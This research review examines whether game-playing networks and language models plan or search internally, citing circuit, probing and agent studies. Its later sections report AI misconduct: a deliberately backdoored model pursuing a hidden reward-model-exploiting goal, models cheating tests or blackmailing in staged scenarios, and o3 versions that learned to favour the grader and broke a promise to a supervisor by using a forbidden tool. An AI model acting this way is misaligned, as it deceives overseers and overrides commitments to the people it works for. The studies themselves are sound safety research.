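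The winning moves in these puzzles were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quieter ones. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected a learned preference for cautious play. When they adjusted the network's internal state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. The preference is probably useful in ordinary games, where few positions call for a sacrifice.

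Given these results, a network that answers from habit may still have worked out a better answer by looking ahead, and researchers who find a planner inside a network can't assume that it controls what the network does. Habits that override planning could make a model less goal-directed than its circuits suggest, but they would be an unreliable safeguard if a small adjustment could remove them.

### What damage reveals about function

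In most of these studies, researchers disable or alter a part and watch what changes. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this approach on a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early video game system, which has 3,510 transistors, and removed the transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

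The transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need at start-up and another did not. None of them is specific to a particular game. Damaging a part shows that a task depends on it, but not what the part computes. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they knew those transistors had no direct role in setting it.

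The warning applies to the planning studies as well as recall research. Calling Leela's layer 12 head a "look-ahead head" could be the same sort of mistake. The drop in the Sokoban network's solve rate is also ambiguous by itself, because clearing the path channels would do similar damage if they held routes memorised from training. Researchers found evidence of search by watching routes grow and compete, reading the weights that extend them, and predicting what would happen if a wall's value changed sign. Causal tracing of facts has no equivalent steps, so it would be unlikely to recognise search even if search were running.

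### The chance of recognising search

The Sokoban network provides the most direct evidence on s, the chance that researchers recognise search when it runs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied the same network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a year before the path-channel analysis. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy, and editing the states it read changed what the network did. They also noticed that the network sometimes paced in circles before an irreversible push, and that its plans changed 60 per cent faster while it did so.

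Yet they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had looked for a value for each plan and found none. They had also checked whether extra thinking time helped most on levels where a standard search algorithm has to examine many positions, and it didn't. The later study found that the strength of a route in the path channels largely serves as its value, so the earlier work had missed this form of search by looking for a separate score.

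One failure followed by one success are too few results to estimate s, and it is unclear how to count Leela, where look-ahead is well established but comparison is not. Still, the conditions for finding planning were much better than in most studies of language models. The researchers already suspected planning and chose tasks that required it. The networks were small, and the researchers could use the board to work out where to look for each part of a plan, which they could not do with a language model. The earlier guess of a quarter for s therefore looks too high for ordinary circuit studies. If s were a tenth, 20 studies that found no search would lower the probability of search from 30 per cent to about 28, instead of 25.

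All three known planners contain many lookup-shaped parts, which supports the earlier assumption that such parts would be unsurprising in a model that searches. But three networks are a small sample, and none of them had to recall facts about the world.

### From games to language models

Whether language models are likely to contain anything similar is a separate question, because Sokoban rewards planning unusually strongly. Each level has a new layout and mistakes can be permanent, so memorised solutions are of little use. A language model can predict most words in ordinary text without any search, and it has to use the same weights for thousands of other tasks.

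The Sokoban network can also reuse its kernels. It applies the same weights three times for each move and carries the unfinished plan over to the next move. A transformer uses each layer only once per forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of a mechanism in every layer that uses it. For example, the tree-path network had to learn its retrieval step in five layers. This makes long searches within one pass hard to learn, which gives the sceptic some support.

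Learning from reward does not seem essential for planning, however. The tree-path transformer learned by predicting tokens, and the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to match the results of searches by an earlier version. But in both cases, the training data consisted of solutions to problems that call for looking ahead. Ordinary text contains some material of this kind, such as proofs and annotated chess games, mixed with a great deal of other text.

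Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison with Sokoban closer. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, which was trained largely this way and began to correct itself in its written reasoning. This resemblance in behaviour doesn't show that the two systems work alike inside. A model that writes out its reasoning can reuse its layers with every new token, much as the Sokoban network does with every move. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a language model better at planning without producing anything like path channels within a single forward pass.

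## Circuit studies of language models

Finding the tables in the Rubik's Cube solver tells us little about the program until we know how it uses the numbers it reads. The same is true of language models, so the most useful circuit studies trace how a model uses a recalled item. In some published cases, the item feeds into another lookup. In others, it becomes a target word that shapes the text leading up to it. In one deliberately trained model, recalled facts served a hidden goal. Several of these cases are latent planning, but none clearly shows a language model comparing alternatives within a forward pass.

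### Recalled items as intermediate steps

The most detailed cases come from Lindsey and colleagues, who used attribution graphs to trace how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each graph covers one prompt and includes error nodes for what the features don't capture, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and these capital-naming features together promote "Austin", which suggests the model is not only recalling a similar sentence it memorised. A shortcut that bypasses Texas operates alongside this route.

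When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, found the features that represented California, and substituted them for the Texas features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". Some replacement features that did not represent US states also changed the answer, but the researchers had to add them more strongly.

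Each step here is a lookup. The first maps a city to its state, and the second maps that state and a request for its capital to a city. The prompt never mentions the state, so the model isn't just matching whole sentences to stored endings. But chaining two lookups doesn't involve comparing options, so this case is consistent with scepticism about inner optimization.

The model that Lindsey and colleagues studied adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other finds the exact last digit only, because a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The researchers call the features involved "lookup table" features, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described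 the school method of carrying the one, which did not appear in their graph of its computation.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active where no sum is written out. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the first volume, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

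In the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Other features are active when the expression has a further step, and they lead the model to use the 9 as an input to the multiplication and answer 27. A researcher who tested only "4 + 5 =" would find the lookup table for addition but not its use in an intermediate step.

### A planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues tested for planning by giving the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

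Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line by writing whatever made sense and choosing a rhyming word at the end.

Changing these features affected the final word only if the researchers did it at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted "like", the word that sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the corresponding word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem that began with the moon's gentle light, adding "green" changed the second line from one about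 a peaceful night to one about a meadow.

This is good evidence that the planned word shapes the line, at least in about half the poems, where the researchers found features for a planned word. The 70 per cent figure measures how often the model follows an inserted word, which may differ from how often it plans one itself.

### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen argue that claims about planning need causal tests, because text can be predictable without being planned. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, a probe could probably predict several later numbers from the model's internal state, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

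They therefore split latent planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the later word.

Their example of failing the second condition is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation would stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would probably write "is" whatever the capital was called, so recalling the answer early has not shaped the text in between.

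The recall that causal tracing detected at the end of "The Space Needle" was early in the same sense. But the researchers supplied the rest of the prompt, so nothing the network recalled could have influenced those words. Their experiments therefore could not have met the second condition, whether or not the network could plan.

The rabbit couplet meets both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether the five Qwen-3 models they studied, the largest with 14 billion parameters, could do the same.

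### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The simplest task, choosing "a" or "an" before a word such as "accountant", requires planning only one word ahead. All five models were right on more than 80 per cent of the examples that needed "a". Only the largest passed 80 per cent on those that needed "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

The smaller models failed even though they could work out the later word. In a related task, a model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, then has to continue "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained but still wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

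In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and fed into features that promote "an". Switching off such planning features reduced accuracy on examples that needed "an". When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying the planning features by five greatly improved its answers. Neither change had much effect on examples that needed "a", presumably because "a" is so common that models write it by default.

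A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" just because the two words often occur together. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only direct effects on the output. These effects were much weaker than when the other features could change. Most of the influence therefore passes through other features that select the article, as expected if the model chooses the article to fit a noun it has already planned.

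Like the 14-billion-parameter model, the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had planning features, but far fewer were active on the examples they got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so training produces it only after simpler ways of improving predictions have run out. Standard training may also do little to encourage planning. A model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, a model does have to continue from its own mistakes, which may be one reason to expect more planning in models trained that way.

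### Rhymes without a plan

The results for couplets were mostly negative. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot line, and it continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They traced the features behind "habit" to two main groups, one responding to sounds such as "et" and the other to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them left the earlier words unchanged. The model seems to have added up a sound and a theme when it produced that word, much as attention heads add up support for "Italy" in factual recall.

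The examined circuit accounted for at least 60 per cent of the prediction, so it could have missed something. But by the same test, Gemma does plan in other settings. In one programming exercise, it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. Before it wrote "digits", the first word of the code, a feature promoted the next word, "sort". Suppressing this feature made Gemma start the program with "max" instead, and the program failed its tests.

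Hanna and Ameisen found similar improvisation in Qwen-3. They collected 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the largest model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line neared its end, features that detect a line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in up to 40 per cent of cases, which satisfies the first condition. The researchers then removed the last word from both the new line and the original, and had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both. Since the new line didn't lead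 to the new rhyme any better than the original did, there was no strong evidence of backward planning.

The researchers did find some shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word became active shortly before that word, often when the word belonged to a phrase like "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary stories sometimes made the models write the whole phrase, and larger models did this more often.

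### Disagreement about where the plan is

Two studies of many open models appear to conflict on how common planning is. In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, and were more accurate in larger models. This was specific to poetry, as probes used to predict eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

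They then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on that information. They copied the state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme into the original poem, and counted how often the second line took on the new rhyme. The rate peaked at 63 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and stayed near zero in the other 13 models. Those 13 changed rhyme only when the researchers patched the last word of the first line, so the models were apparently reading the rhyme from that word throughout the second line.

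In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads move nearly all of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, around layer 30 of 62. Transferring the rhyme through those heads alone changed it 57 per cent of the time. The estimates are imprecise because they come from five pairs of poems with 20 samples each, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large to be sampling error. Steering the three largest models by a second method showed the same pattern.

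Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal in the 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

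The two studies therefore largely agree on what happens at the line break and differ mainly over what to conclude from the last word. Changing the state at the last word is a weak test of planning because, like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the poem, it would also change the rhyme of a model that did not plan ahead and used the earlier word only when it reached the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They took second lines that each model had written, removed the first line of the poem and the final word of the second, and asked the model to supply a new ending. If the model had written the line to lead to a particular rhyme, it should still tend to produce that rhyme without the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their original one.

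This seems to contradict the Qwen-3 result, but the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, which could have hidden differences between the two contexts. Their steering also relied on features they could identify automatically, and they missed some relevant features. The plans Maar and colleagues detected may also be short. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the effect of steering on the words before the rhyme, and they usually matter only towards the end of the line. In one example, steering changed the closing words from "every trick" to "sun and rain" and left the start of the line unchanged. A plan that covers a closing phrase would pass the removal test and fit the short plans Hanna and Ameisen found.

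The results on articles differ in a similar way. When Maar and colleagues steered models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", all 23 became more likely to use the right article for the new answer. This is a weaker test than getting "an" right 80 per cent of the time. The steering may also have acted partly on the article, since the questions used to construct it differed in both the noun and the article. So there is fair evidence that small models have some of the machinery for planning a word or two ahead, but evidence of a target chosen before a whole line begins is limited to a few models.

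### A goal that relies on recalled facts

All these targets are single words, such as "rabbit", and don't raise safety concerns. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to which researchers had deliberately given the hidden goal of exploiting biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about these biases, such as a supposed preference for poems that refer to themselves. They then trained it to exploit some of the biases, and it also exploited others that it knew about only from the documents.

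In this model, features for reward model biases were active at the markers between user and assistant turns, even in conversations about something else. When a user asked for a poem, these features contributed to an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features removed the verse.

The model needed recall to pursue this goal, because its behavior depended on which biases it recalled. Someone who studied only the association between poems and self-reference would find an ordinary lookup and could easily group it with factual recall, such as recalling the location of the Space Needle. Causal tracing also tends to miss components like the goal features, because they are active whatever the prompt is about.

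This case shows that a model can use lookups and still have a goal. It doesn't show how often goals arise by accident, since the researchers trained this one in on purpose. It also isn't clearly inner optimization. The features could work like a standing instruction, "do what reward models like", which triggers whichever remembered bias fits the request. The model could then behave in a goal-directed way without comparing possible answers.

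### A represented target or a search

The rabbit couplet comes closest to search, because the model represented two candidates before selecting one. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering multiple possibilities. Whether this amounts to search depends on how the model selected "rabbit".

A simple explanation, based on the graph, is that features for the rhyme sound promote words with the right ending, and the carrot in the first line presumably gives "rabbit" more support than "habit". The word with the most support then guides the line. Up to that point, the model selects the word as it selects "Italy" in factual recall, by adding up support for each candidate, except that it holds the word for later instead of outputting it immediately.

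In the Sokoban network, the representation of a route weakened because of a wall further along it, so the network was comparing routes by where they led. The equivalent in a poem would be for the features for "rabbit" to weaken at the line break because no sensible line could end with that word. None of these studies tested for this, but researchers could do so by choosing first lines whose most obvious rhyme is hard to end a sensible second line with, and checking whether the features for that rhyme fade before the second line starts.

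The experiments with inserted words are slight evidence against such a check. The model usually wrote towards "green" or "rabbit" even when the inserted word didn't fit the rhyme, so the mechanism that builds the line appears to use whatever target it is given. But the researchers may have inserted the words strongly enough to override a check that would normally work.

The graphs also don't show what determines where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small", the features for opposites act largely by changing where those heads attend. A comparison between "rabbit" and "habit" could be missing from the graphs for the same reason.

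On present evidence, these models represent a target and write towards it, but nobody has shown that they search for the target. The accountant case is simpler, since it involves one recalled noun and an article that has to agree with it. The sceptic's inductive argument assumed that no mechanism examined so far was search. That assumption still stands, but only because the rabbit study left the question open. The stronger claim that stored patterns can only produce the next word is wrong, because a recalled word can also influence the words that come before it.

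### How many steps fit into one pass

A language model might search even if no study has found it doing so. Working out a plan's consequences takes several steps that depend on one another, so it helps to know how many dependent steps a model can do without writing them down. Researchers have measured this most directly by asking models for chains of facts like the one from Dallas to Austin.

Such measurements can easily overstate how well a model reasons. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had seen her name and "United States" in the same training text might answer correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might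 have appeared together in training.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests whether models can combine facts without writing out the intermediate step. It uses invented facts so that models cannot have already memorized the answers. After training on these facts, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. This shows that models can combine facts instead of recalling a memorized answer, but suggests that knowing two facts separately isn't enough to combine them.

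*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic recent figures. It tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with written reasoning switched off. One set of questions linked real facts, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" The researchers used a question only if the model knew every fact in it, and they removed chains of facts in which a direct link between distant items offered a shortcut.

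Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families combined two remembered facts correctly 37 to 64 per cent of the time. None combined four facts correctly more than 12 per cent of the time. A chain of four facts has three joins, so if every join had succeeded at the best two-fact rate, about 26 per cent of the chains would have been correct (0.64³). The actual decline is steeper, as we would expect if the models were running out of layers, though other explanations are possible.

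The models did far better when the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains. All three models combined two facts perfectly and combined three facts at least 94 per cent of the time. Kimi succeeded 58 per cent of the time with five facts and 29 per cent with six. This is probably because attention can fetch a fact from the prompt in many layers, whereas a remembered fact is available only in the layers that store it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly but do not use it in higher layers. The layers that store the second fact may already have run by then. This explanation is not settled, because *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps of a chain follow the order of the layers.

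Another of the tests is closer to search. Detkov and colleagues listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked the same three models for a point exactly one, two or three steps from a given start. The models could name a direct neighbour almost every time, but they named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time and a point three steps away 12 to 24 per cent of the time. In networks like these, a point chosen at random would be two steps away about 14 per cent of the time and three steps away about a quarter of the time, so the models did no better than guessing at three steps. The small transformer that found paths through trees shows that the architecture can do much better after training on such problems, so ordinary training evidently doesn't teach this kind of search well.

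These results are the best evidence for the sceptic's argument from limited depth. A model that can't reliably follow two connections in a single pass is unlikely to be comparing long plans in one. The results don't exclude a shallow comparison of a few options, or a search over material the model was trained on heavily, as chess networks were on chess.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to a trillion tokens. The models read three people's birth years, then read that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Even at the largest scale, no model reliably beat the 33 per cent expected from guessing. But the large released models that Detkov and colleagues tested answer two-step questions about facts in the prompt perfectly, so models do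 gain this ability with enough scale and training.

The strongest closed models can probably do more of their reasoning without written steps. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), and that some architectural changes had the same effect. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, and finds that recent ones increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail.

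OpenAI has also published its perplexity figures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. If perplexity drives this ability, it would have looked stagnant in measurements from 2023 to 2025, just before it began to rise. The improvement could come from longer chains of recall, better shortcuts or something closer to search, and a score on hard problems can't show which.

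Changing the architecture could remove the depth limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that in a recurrent design, the last layer's output can return to the first layer for more processing without becoming text. According to the essay, developers now use this technique. A recurrent model could apply the same lookup to its earlier results, as the Sokoban network does with its kernels, so the current argument from limited depth would not apply to it.

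## Evidence from agentic tasks

An agent built on a language model runs the network thousands of times on a single task. It writes reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and continues. The limits on unwritten reasoning apply to each of those forward passes separately. The argument from lookup supports a conclusion about agents only if its sixth step is true, that a model must search within its forward passes to pursue a goal over many steps.

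### The argument from limited depth

The best case for that step comes from the LessWrong post of March 2026 that describes language models as giant tables of shallow circuits. It starts with the small number of steps a network can do in sequence. To compute one number in a matrix multiplication, GPT-3 typically adds up 12,288 products, which takes 14 rounds if it adds them in pairs. Each of its 96 layers performs several such multiplications one after another, so a forward pass takes several thousand elementary steps in a row, whether the question is hard or easy. Korf's cube solver, by comparison, examined hundreds of billions of positions one at a time.

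The program that runs the model then keeps a single token from the pass. The post estimates that a token carries about ten bits of information, enough to pick one option out of roughly a thousand. A commenter on the post compared written reasoning to a row of copies of the same person. Each copy hears what the previous one said, thinks for about a second, and repeats it to the next with one word added. General-purpose search would be awkward for such a row because it seems to need long computations on a detailed picture of the situation, and little of that picture fits into a word.

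The post also draws on its author's observations of how models behave. Models facing a hard problem tended to try one strategy after another, and less often used the details of a failed attempt to work out a better one. Similarly, models that cheated on tests or resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios seemed to take an opportunity when it came up. They didn't carefully hide what they had done or make it part of a larger plan, whereas a capable optimizer with its own aim would be expected to.

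These observations are consistent with each other. If forward passes are shallow and little information carries over from one to the next, trying familiar tricks in turn should be easier than following an elaborate plan.

### How shallow passes combine

Some readers of the post pointed out that the comparison with a row of people leaves out attention, which also passes on internal states from earlier positions. For each token, attention in GPT-3 stores two vectors of 12,288 numbers in each of 96 layers, or about 2.4 million numbers in total.

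This route is wide, but it doesn't add depth. Layer 50 at a later position can use only what layers 1 to 49 produced at earlier ones, so information keeps moving up the stack and runs out of layers at the top, however many positions it crosses. Writing a token removes the limit, because the token enters the network again at the first layer. For GPT-3 and an answer of 500 tokens, the two routes compare as follows:

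| Route to later positions | Capacity per token | Longest chain of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to earlier internal states | about 2.4 million numbers | 96 |
| The written token | at most 16 bits | 48,000 |

The routes complement each other. If a model has assessed several options at earlier positions, the word "second" may be enough to identify one of them, and the model can then retrieve the details through attention.

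Suppose an agent is looking for a file in a tree of folders. One forward pass maps "this folder contains subfolders" to "open the first one", another maps "nothing here" to "go back up and open the next one", and a third maps "the file is here" to "stop". Each of these mappings could be a lookup, but together with a transcript that records which folders the agent has opened, they amount to a search.

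In Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, the machine's control is a finite table. For each combination of internal state and symbol under the reading head, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With a suitable table and enough tape, such a machine can run any program, including Korf's. A language model that reads and extends its own transcript works similarly, with the forward pass in place of the table.

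Step 6 is therefore false as a general claim. But Turing's machine shows only what a table and a tape can do, and training may not produce the right table entries. Errors are another obstacle. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of an uncorrected mistake, a chain of 500 steps would be correct less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent has some protection because the results of its commands can reveal mistakes that it would otherwise have repeated in its text. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models deliberate in this way or mostly run through familiar tricks.

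### A model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour and internal states together. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, navigated mazes drawn in text. It could see the whole maze, including its own position and the goal, and it reasoned in writing before choosing one of four moves. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls.

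A standard search algorithm supplied the optimal moves for comparison. On average, 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal in the smallest mazes and 79 per cent in the largest. The model made no mistakes in mazes without interior walls, but chose an optimal move only two-thirds of the time in the densest ones. Reflecting or rotating the mazes, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on habits such as heading for one corner.

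The model also succeeded in every run when the researchers added a locked door and a key, fetching the key and opening the door to reach the goal. But when they removed the door and left the useless key in place, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training data associates keys with progress in games. If so, the model was pursuing the goal in its instructions while a stored pattern diverted it, and describing it as only a planner or only a lookup table would be incomplete.

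The researchers trained probes on the model's internal states to find out what it represented. One probe used a state from just before the model began to reason, along with the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was on that square with about 70 per cent accuracy. It usually located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares, but it recovered walls poorly. The model seems to have had a rough map of the maze before it began to reason.

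The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against this map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the decoded one. They take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the real maze predicted the model's moves better (87 per cent) than the decoded one did (82.5 per cent). The probe therefore missed some of the model's information about the maze, and some of the mistakes may have been optimal in the decoded maze only by chance.

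A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once. Before the model began reasoning, the probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row 0.1 per cent of the time, but that is a weak baseline. Real routes contain straight stretches, so a probe that detected only the first direction could get several moves right by repeating it. The result is evidence of a vague plan at most.

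After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map that probes decoded from its states fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while their accuracy on the next move rose sharply to 66.5 per cent. The probes decoded sequences of five or more moves better from the states before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing the next action.

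They couldn't use the model's probabilities to measure how certain it was about a move, because by the end of its reasoning the model had already chosen a move in its text, and that move had a probability close to 1. This also matters for the argument from lookup. Someone who studied only the forward pass that outputs "LEFT" might find little more than copying from that reasoning, and could wrongly conclude that no deliberation had taken place.

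Decoding a map doesn't prove that the model uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced internal states with ones from a maze in which the goal or the model stood elsewhere. Replacing a single layer's states where the probes had found the map had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they replaced the states in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the maze tokens comes close to showing the model a different maze, so we learn little from it about how the model uses its map. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, editing the decoded plan changed what the network did. The grid-world study has no equivalent result, and Arghal and colleagues describe the causal question as open.

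Their pilot tests also support the lookup post. When part of the maze stayed hidden until the model came near, GPT-OSS-20B walked into known dead ends and retraced its steps for no reason. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next move and rarely with what it had already tried. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, behaved the same way, except that it didn't walk into walls. This closely matches the post's description of models that make little use of their failed attempts. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to mazes. If so, the failures reflect a gap in particular skills more than a general limit.

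### Recalled plans and constructed plans

One way to separate recalled plans from constructed ones is to change the names in a problem and keep its structure. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues did this with Blocksworld, a classic exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks by moving one block at a time. Their disguised version replaces the action names with unrelated words, so that picking up a block might become "attack". The rules are the same, and the prompt states them in full. A conventional planning program finds the same solutions in both versions, while a system that recalls solutions to familiar block problems should do much worse on the disguised one.

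In their tests from 2024, the best ordinary language model solved about 63 per cent of the plain problems, but none solved even 5 per cent of the disguised ones. This is strong evidence that those models depended on familiar wording. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98 per cent of the plain problems and 53 per cent of the disguised ones. It still depended to some extent on familiar wording, but it could evidently do more than retrieve stock solutions. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are better treated as a minimum for current systems than as a description of them.

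Success on a disguised blocks problem counts against simple recall of the answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced the plan. A model that reasons at length can search in its written reasoning by proposing a move, checking it against the rules and trying another if it fails. The model could also have learned to translate the substitute words back into blocks and then recall a solution. A low score is ambiguous too, because a model may be able to search but fail to keep track of what the substitute words mean.

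### Models that aim to please their graders

Worries about inner optimization are mostly about goals that come from training, whereas in mazes and block problems the researcher supplies the goal. The clearest recent evidence about goals that come from training involves reward-seeking, a tendency to work out what the grader will reward and do that. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically.

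In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models side with the grader or with users by changing what the models believed about each one's preferences. They trained the models on invented documents, a method Slocum and colleagues had found good at implanting false facts. One copy of a model read thousands of documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

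The researchers added the reversal because the documents in early trials described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please its users. The researchers checked the improved method on models they had deliberately trained to favour the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, though the model trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader.

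They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend was strong on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

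One evaluation made the conflict more serious. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In one condition the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing tasks and leadership wants honesty, and in the other condition the reverse. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
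|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at close to that 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so this was its normal behaviour. It mostly stopped once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

This result bears directly on the argument from lookup. Both versions had to recall an implanted fact about the grader, and may have done so with a mechanism like the one that recalls the Space Needle's city. They differed mainly in what they did with the fact. Højmark and colleagues found that neither better absorption of the documents nor more frequent recall due to longer reasoning adequately explained the change in the later versions. Reinforcement learning had apparently altered one of the model's aims, which a study of factual recall would not be designed to detect.

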